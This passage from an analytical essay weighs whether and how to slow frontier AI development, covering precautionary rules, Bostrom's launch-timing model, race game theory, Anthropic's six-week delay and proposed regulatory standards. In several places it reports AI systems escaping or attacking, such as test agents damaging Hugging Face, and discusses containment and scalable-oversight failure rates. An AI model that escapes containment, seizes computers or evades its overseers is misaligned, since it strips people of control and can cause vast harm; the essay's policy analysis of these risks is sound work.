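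His principle therefore gives fairly good support to a delay but weak support to a permanent ban, at least for people who want what a superintelligence could offer. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel makes the more basic objection that Gardiner's conditions make a decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. He concludes that the principle doesn't tell people what to do when precautions are expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any one rule captures what people mean by precaution, arguing that a collection of practices from navigation captures it better.

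### Dangers on both sides

Precautions can be dangerous too. Suppose a government bans an AI that designs medicines because somebody might use it to design a virus. Patients may die for lack of those medicines. If the government has to prevent every possible risk to health, it can neither allow the AI nor ban it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes in *The Paralyzing Principle* that universal precaution would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all".

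He argues against an extreme rule that calls for regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Defenders of precaution reply that most versions of the principle apply only to serious dangers, and that acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous. This is a good reply if the choice is between extinction and a few years' delay in new medicines, but it doesn't help if both choices could lead to catastrophe.

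Sunstein himself defends a narrower rule. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly, and even Harsanyi could accept them. Only the third would justify a method other than calculating expected value.

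Fourteen years later, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, still called that rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. He thinks it can be attractive when nobody can assign probabilities, or when very bad outcomes are more likely than usual. But he is wary of it when eliminating a danger would also eliminate very large gains, and he warns against regulating away a chance of "miracles". AI developers believe AI offers such a chance, so his view doesn't settle the matter for either side.

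Steel offers a better way out of the paralysis. He thinks every application of the precautionary principle should specify the harm, the evidence needed to trigger action, and the precaution to take. The precaution should also be proportionate, which he defines as consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

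The rule "if an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" fails the consistency test. A government that applied it to AI might have to enforce the ban by bombing data centres in other countries. This could possibly start a nuclear war, so the rule also forbids the ban.

The rule could instead require credible scientific evidence of a route to catastrophe, and replace the ban with a delay while the developer gathers evidence of safety. This new rule is consistent if nobody has comparable evidence that the delay would cause a catastrophe. To meet the efficiency test, the government would have to let the developer use the system on isolated computers if this would be as safe as not using it.

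Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence isn't enough by itself, since the evidence that a precaution would cause harm may meet it too. His consistency test reveals this problem but can't always solve it. If there were equally good evidence that building a superintelligence and delaying it could each cause a catastrophe, a rule based on that standard would recommend neither.

### Repeated gambles with ruin

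In a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors argue that expected value is a bad guide when a loss would be permanent. They call such a loss ruin. Like Yampolskiy, they warn that repeatedly taking small risks of ruin eventually leads to it, but they also explain how each gamble can look good on its own.

A bet with a 99% chance of increasing a player's wealth by half and a 1% chance of wiping it out has an average return of 48.5% a round. But a player who stakes everything on each of 500 rounds has a 99.3% chance of ending with nothing. The average stays high only because about one player in 150 ends up extremely rich. Humanity is a single player, so other players' gains can't make up for its ruin.

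An economist could answer that the mistake is to average money instead of well-being. A player who had grown rich should soon stop, according to a calculation based on well-being like Jones's. Still, a company or government could easily make the gambler's mistake if it judged each new system separately, by that system's benefits and small risk.

Taleb and his co-authors exempt local harms from their rule and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for them. They put nuclear power in this group because a reactor accident would not destroy the world. The same distinction resolves Harsanyi's worry about crossing the street, since a traffic accident doesn't end humanity. The strength of the ruin argument depends on the evidence that an activity could lead to ruin. Taleb and his co-authors applied the rule to genetically modified crops, which they thought could do irreversible harm on a global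 scale, but scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones.

The argument also depends on the gamble being repeated. If one successful superintelligence made all later systems safe, humanity would take the risk only once. Humanity already faces other risks of ruin, such as pandemics and asteroids. If AI reduced those risks by more than the risk it added, the argument would favour building it.

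The practical lesson is to limit the total risk and divide it among models, as aviation regulators divide it among an aircraft's systems. If society would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from the next 50 frontier models together, each model could have a risk of about 1 in 50,000. A developer who used the whole 0.1% for one model would leave nothing for the other 49.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

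Giving great weight to catastrophes also creates a problem, because very large stakes can outweigh very small probabilities. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by magic. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, so he promises a reward worth a quadrillion wallets. The expected reward is now a thousand wallets, so a person who simply maximises expected value should hand theirs over. If you thought the chance was even lower, he could make up for it by promising a larger reward.

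In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson objected to a strong form of precaution, a rule that would stop any activity that might possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The precaution itself might possibly cause a catastrophe, so the rule would also count against taking it. The same weakness affects Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and they give up little by believing. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe.

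Some arguments about AI do have this flaw. Someone might argue that nobody should write a chess program because it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to human extinction, which would prevent many trillions of future people from existing. But there is also a tiny chance that the program will inspire someone who goes on to save humanity. Nobody can say which chance is larger, so neither is a good reason for or against writing the program.

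Bengio replies that AI risk in general is a different case, because many experts' estimates aren't tiny. He cites the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, which matters even without counting future generations or imagining infinite harm. At 0.01%, which is above LeCun's estimate, the expected loss would still be 800,000 lives.

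Survey estimates of catastrophic risk from AI cover the whole future of the technology. The risk from one company's next model could be thousands of times smaller, and for many AI products it is close to zero. Someone who wants to stop a particular system therefore has to explain how it could lead to catastrophe, not just cite a survey. But the risk isn't necessarily tiny just because the estimates are unreliable. If a developer has no good evidence about a model that might escape its control, people should not assume that the probability of catastrophe is one in a trillion.

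### A precautionary rule for developers

The rule that best survives these objections shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but only when credible evidence shows how a step could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The developer should not take that step until it has shown that the risk is below an agreed limit, unless holding back would create a comparably credible danger of catastrophe.

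A developer would have to meet this rule before training a model that might be able to escape containment and resist shutdown, but not before releasing a program that reads X-rays. If the evidence showed only that the risk was between one in a billion and 5%, the developer would have to wait, because it had not ruled out the higher figure. It would also have to add the risk to those of other systems, so that a long series of individually acceptable steps didn't create an unacceptable total risk.

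The developer should leave a margin for what it doesn't know. When toxicologists find a dose that is acceptable for animals, they usually divide it by 100 before they apply it to people. They do this because they can't be sure how sensitive people are, not because they believe people are 100 times as sensitive. A developer whose tests might understate what a model can do could likewise strengthen its safeguards well before the tests show that the model is dangerous.

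Regulators, in turn, should accept the cheapest precaution that brings the risk below the limit and let the developer proceed once it has made its case.

A developer that wants to go ahead will probably appeal to the exception. It may say that if it waits, a less careful rival will build the system first and cause the catastrophe the delay was meant to prevent. It would need evidence for this claim as good as the critics' evidence that its own system is dangerous. The mere possibility of such a rival doesn't justify going ahead, just as the mere possibility of catastrophe doesn't justify banning a chess program.

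## What does caution cost, and does it help if rivals do not follow?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year's delay in building it would mean about 31 million deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

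Delay would also cost money. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year than without it. A superintelligence might also reduce other dangers, for example by helping governments avoid wars or stop pandemics. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a superintelligence would halve that chance. A year's delay would then add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so it would make humanity safer only if it lowered the risk of extinction from AI by more than that.

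People can keep using today's models while developers hold back the next one, so a delay means losing only the benefits the next model would have added.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people may do well to accept a large risk. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die from the operation but will certainly die without treatment.

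His simplest model compares building a superintelligence now with never building one. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, new medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

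(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch. Each year of delay lets safety research lower the risk further, but some people die before the launch. The table shows the delays that maximise average lifespan in this model, using figures from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

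| How much of the remaining risk research removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when research makes slow but useful progress. Very fast progress soon makes the system safe enough, and when there is almost no progress, people gain little by waiting.

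Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should stop waiting when the risk falls to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

*m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), *m₁* is the rate afterwards (about 0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the answer is about 19%. At a risk of 10%, another year of research would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die during that year.

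The model's results change a lot with its assumptions. If people care 3% less about each later year of life and research makes no progress, the best choice at a 50% risk changes from launching to never launching. If the risk starts at 99% and research removes only 0.1% of it a year, the best wait is 825 years. When Bostrom also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good, most of the waits get shorter.

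In a more detailed model, he assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, with very fast progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about a year after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before putting it into general use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

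### What the model leaves out

Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. That is wise, because one simplification greatly affects the results. He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But most people die old, and the actual death rate is less than 0.8% a year (62 million deaths among about 8 billion people). A short delay would therefore lead to less than a third as many deaths as the model implies. With the actual death rate, his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20% and research removed a tenth of it each year, people should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

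The model also counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can use the same formula, replacing the yearly death rate with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1% and a superintelligence would remove it, the acceptable risk falls to just under 1%. Reducing the risk from 20% to that level would take 29 years.

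Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also compares the danger of launching with the danger of waiting. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few people who hope to be cured.

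Bostrom's pause near the end also assumes that developers can keep a finished superintelligence confined while they study it. In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If a superintelligence escaped during the pause, it would be too late to use what researchers had learned. People who doubt that containment would hold should therefore want more of the delay to come before anyone builds the system.

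Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model is wrong about what most people want. If they were offered a thousand years of life in exchange for a 20% chance that everyone dies in 2030, he expects they would think the offer was mad. They may care more about their grandchildren, their country or humanity's future than about living a very long time. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young care about the old and the old care about the young.

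The surgery comparison is still useful because advocates of caution sometimes overlook the harm that waiting can do. But a heart patient who expects a better surgeon next year, and is unlikely to die before then, should wait. Bostrom himself says that people should wait longer if other medicine lengthens their lives. If they knew that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching a superintelligence.

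### The fear of waiting alone

Bostrom's models mostly assume that one person could choose the launch date. But several companies and countries are trying to build these systems, and each worries about what the others will do. The table simplifies this to two developers. In each cell, the first number is the value of the result to developer A, and the second is its value to developer B.

| | B holds back | B races |
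|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would most like to hold back together, because that gives them time to make their systems safe. A developer that races alone wins the market but runs a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that holds back alone does worst, because it loses the market and still faces the danger from its rival's system.

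Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so A should hold back only if *q* is above two-thirds. If each is less confident than that in the other, both may race even though both would prefer that neither did.

More rivals make this harder. If A has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 66%, which is just too low.

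With verification, A could learn quickly that B has started to race. A could then resume work after losing only a little ground, so holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. A would now hold back if *q* were above one-half. B could make the same calculation, which would give A more reason to trust B.

Enforcement can do more, by making it better to hold back whatever the rival does. If a government imposed a penalty worth 3 on any developer that raced, racing would be worth 0 when the rival held back and −1 when the rival raced too. Holding back would be worth 4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

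Trust is not enough if a developer would rather win than see everyone hold back. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would race even if it were certain B would not. The same penalty would still work, since it would reduce the 5 to 2. The value a developer places on winning depends on how dangerous it thinks the system is. A developer that expects a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone would see little to gain from building it first, while one that shares LeCun's view may see a great deal to gain. Evidence of danger that convinced both sides could therefore make a joint pause easier to reach.

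It is harder to say whether one developer should hold back if its rivals won't. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one developer drops out, the total risk falls from 19% to 10%. But suppose the first superintelligence will prevent any later one from doing harm, and that a careful developer's system has a 5% risk while a careless rival's has a 20% risk. The careful developer would then quadruple the risk by letting its rival go first. This is the best argument for staying in the race, but it holds only if the developer really is much more careful than its rival, and most developers probably believe they are.

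A developer with a lead can delay without falling behind if the delay is shorter than the time its rival needs to catch up. Bostrom thinks this is one of the less risky kinds of pause, because it needs no new law or agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart, so the pause can't last long.

### Slower, but not stopped

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. But he also wants developers to slow down.

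He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the chance of something going badly wrong. He used to see little point in slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

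Two events in 2026 persuaded him that this time was necessary. AI began to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan starts with placing outside evaluators inside each company to check whether it keeps its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. In the payoff table's terms, they would provide verification, though Mowshowitz says the companies are withholding some access to protect their trade secrets. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try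 to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Mowshowitz also points out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies only if the United States pauses alone, because China would not get ahead if it paused too. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered, and suspects the answer is no.

Amodei could reply that such a pause isn't feasible, because an authoritarian government might cheat in secret. That is a serious problem and a reason to work on inspections, but it doesn't show that a pause would be bad if everyone kept to it. His other objections to a joint pause are that people would lose the benefits of AI and that he believes developers can build it safely. The lost benefits count much more against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few years, and his belief about safety is the claim his critics want him to support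 with evidence. Amodei's own estimate of what researchers could do with the time seems to favour a pause of a year or two that everyone joined.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Unlike OpenAI's September pause, the delay did not follow an incident.

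Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try out a rule requiring its researchers to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

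Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay. His reason, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, is that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a lead over China. So the delay would set Anthropic back considerably against American rivals, but it would not by itself let China get ahead.

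Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's price change is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can announce some caution without frightening its shareholders.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November, since a company may also delay because chips arrive late or a design needs more work. They also can't easily judge whether the extra weeks have made the model safer. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but the company will judge that progress itself. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to answer some of these questions if the company lets them see the evidence and publish what they find.

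Six weeks also has to be weighed against how fast Anthropic is now moving. Its models have been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, is confident that the speed-up doesn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says this figure is very uncertain.

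At that speed, Anthropic makes about as much progress in 46 weeks as it used to make in 87, so it could stop all work for six weeks of the year and still advance far faster than before. It has actually delayed only one stage of one model's training.

METR's estimate could be too high or too low, and METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for more sources of error. It could be too high because it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than on real work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment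 to finish.

Readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some of the missing material concerned possible bottlenecks to progress. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the omissions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. He may well be right, but the secrecy also makes it harder for Anthropic's rivals, whom its example is supposed to persuade, to believe that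 it is slowing down.

### Resilience instead of restraint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that restricting AI development is the wrong approach, and would rather make society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments are slow to adopt new technology.

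A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put the defence elsewhere, such as in the filters that email companies use to catch fraud. Such defences are especially useful when rivals won't cooperate, because a country can improve them without anyone else's agreement.

But recovery requires survivors who still have the power to act. A bank can repay fraud victims, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Resilience can help prevent such a catastrophe by making it harder for an AI to seize computers or obtain a dangerous virus, but these defences have to work before the harm becomes irreversible.

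Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that slow adoption gives people time to notice problems while they are small. METR's findings don't refute this, since a company can develop AI faster without hospitals or law firms adopting it any sooner. But slow adoption gives little protection against a loss of control, because a system that escapes from its developer's computers can do harm before any customer has adopted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

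Someone who favours resilience can also favour a slower pace. Companies need time to repair their software, and governments to set up controls on genetic material. If AI capabilities advance twice as fast, they have half as long to do this before each new danger arrives.

### Who gains power from a pause?

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public, could afford to follow safety rules more easily than a start-up could. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train anyway.

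Governments are harder to restrain. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where there is less public oversight and somebody could use AI to help stage a coup. An international ban without that exemption would avoid some of these dangers, but it would need strict enforcement everywhere, and the enforcing body might become the start of a worldwide tyranny. He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent because nobody would ever decide when to end it.

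A race also concentrates power. A company or country that built a superintelligence first and kept control of it might become more powerful than any government in history. The models now speeding up Anthropic's research are ones it has not released. If a pause covered only the release of new models, only developers would have the most capable AI, so a pause should also cover training and internal use.

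Bostrom suggests a more limited arrangement that would avoid many of these problems. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced and close to building something dangerous, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. This would not require a world government. But it would be easier to cheat on than a full ban, since a country could continue research in smaller data centres.

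### Who may accept the risk?

Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation and takes the risk alone, but a company that builds a superintelligence takes the risk for everybody, including people who have never heard of the company. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they go ahead.

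One objection to delay is that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to benefit if it comes later. If a healthy majority voted to wait, some of these people would die during the delay.

Building superintelligence now and delaying it both impose a risk of death on people who object. But voters can end a delay next year if they decide it does too much harm, whereas nobody could reverse a catastrophe. During a delay, the dying would also still have whatever help existing medicine and narrower AI can give, while a catastrophe would kill people whether or not they had wanted superintelligence. The deaths during a delay still matter, but these differences mean that taking the irreversible risk requires broader agreement than waiting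 does.

Even a majority can't consent on behalf of the minority, but democracies often impose risks that some people voted against, for example by allowing nuclear power stations. They usually publish limits on these risks and have courts and elections to correct mistakes. No government has held a vote on how much risk of extinction a company may take. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

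Consent also has to be informed. A surgeon who asks a patient to accept a 5% risk of death has to explain where the figure comes from, and a patient who accepts that risk has not agreed to a 20% one. The public cannot yet give informed consent to a superintelligence, because researchers disagree widely about the danger and the companies keep much of the evidence to themselves.

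## What standard should developers have to meet before going on?

A standard for AI developers has to specify what they must show, to whom, by when, and what happens if they can't. Pilot licensing specifies all four. A student pilot must show an examiner that she can land safely before she carries passengers, and if she fails, she may not carry them. Most of the standards proposed for AI developers leave at least one of the four unspecified.

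### Reasonable care

In most countries, a company that carelessly injures somebody has to pay for the harm. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $10 million monitoring system would cut the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points. The system would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so a developer that went without it would be careless.

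A developer can't defend itself by saying that its rivals are no better. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them.

Under this standard, a developer has to justify its precautions to a court only after someone has been harmed. That works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes, because there might be no court left and because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion.

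The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify. His proposal would give developers a reason to worry about catastrophes, but courts could act only after an accident. Lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to combine liability with power to act before one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block dangerous models.

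### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more. An employer must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal ruled that a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death as generally intolerable, whatever the benefits, if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company may go ahead only if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

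Human extinction would kill every member of the public, so a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 from AI would by itself reach HSE's limit on the risk to any one person. But HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, and suggests that one killing 50 or more should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If that limit kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion per year for 8 billion deaths, which is 80 million times stricter than 1 in 10,000. HSE never meant its figures for human extinction, so someone would have to choose a new limit.

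The duty to keep reducing risk is easier to carry over to AI. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. Even if each life were valued at $1 million, the precaution would be worth $8 billion, so a developer could hardly refuse to spend $50 million on it. To make this calculation, the developer needs to know roughly how much the precaution would reduce the risk, but not the total risk. Inspectors in older industries usually start from established good practice, but AI developers are still working out what good practice is.

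### A ceiling on the risk

Another approach is to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, as regulators do for aviation and nuclear accidents. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that such limits are the most principled basis for a decision because they directly address the risk people care about. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so they advise companies to use the limits mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

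For example, a regulator might decide that a model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic. Experts might judge that a model would exceed that limit if it could guide a novice through certain laboratory work. Developers would then test for that ability, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a pandemic. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the limit on risk.

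The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

The history behind the name is disputed. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Guardian's 2025 report on Tegmark's proposal gave the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability. He said the calculations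 showed that the atmosphere could not catch fire.

If Bethe was right, the story is a poor precedent for a numerical limit. The physicists could compare how much energy a fire in the air would produce with how much it would lose. Nobody has similar equations for a superintelligence. Tegmark and three colleagues measured how often a weaker AI could oversee a stronger one in four games. When the stronger side was capable enough to win about ten out of eleven ordinary contests, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% in the other three. Tegmark has put the Compton constant at about 90%, but the games are very different from overseeing a superintelligence. His demand that companies publish a figure is still useful because others could then challenge the assumptions behind it.

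### Prohibition until there is agreement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute published the statement in October 2025, and Bengio was among the first to sign.

This standard puts the burden of proof on the developers and gives the public a say. But the statement doesn't define consensus. If 70% of researchers thought a system was safe and 30% expected it to kill everyone, most people would probably want to wait. If only Yampolskiy and a few others objected, it would be harder to say. Someone would also have to decide when a model was, or was about to become, a superintelligence.

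Two bills in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, go further. They would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal system of safety review is working. According to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. This threshold is easy to enforce, but the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

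### What developers promise now

Companies have mostly written their own standards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have such safeguards during development.

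OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The leaders may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though they promise to say so publicly and to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the safety reviews that OpenAI now requires between stages of a model's development.

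Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic did delay its next model in November, but it can end a voluntary delay at any time.

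So both companies accept that a rival's conduct could change what they owe the public. This is understandable in a race, but the standards could weaken when competition is fiercest and a safeguard is most likely to be missing.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published an evaluation of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 52%. Most of the companies had not given a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said what level of capability would make them pause. The evaluation came before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, and it measured what companies had written, not how they behaved.

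The White House Accord of September 2026 added promises about internal and external audits. It is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) explains. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but has little to check against if the company has promised only to minimise risk "sufficiently".

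### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that outsiders could measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual tokens probabilities *q₁*, *q₂* and so on up to *qₙ*, then

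log-perplexity = −(ln *q₁* + ln *q₂* + … + ln *qₙ*) / *n*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A model that gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

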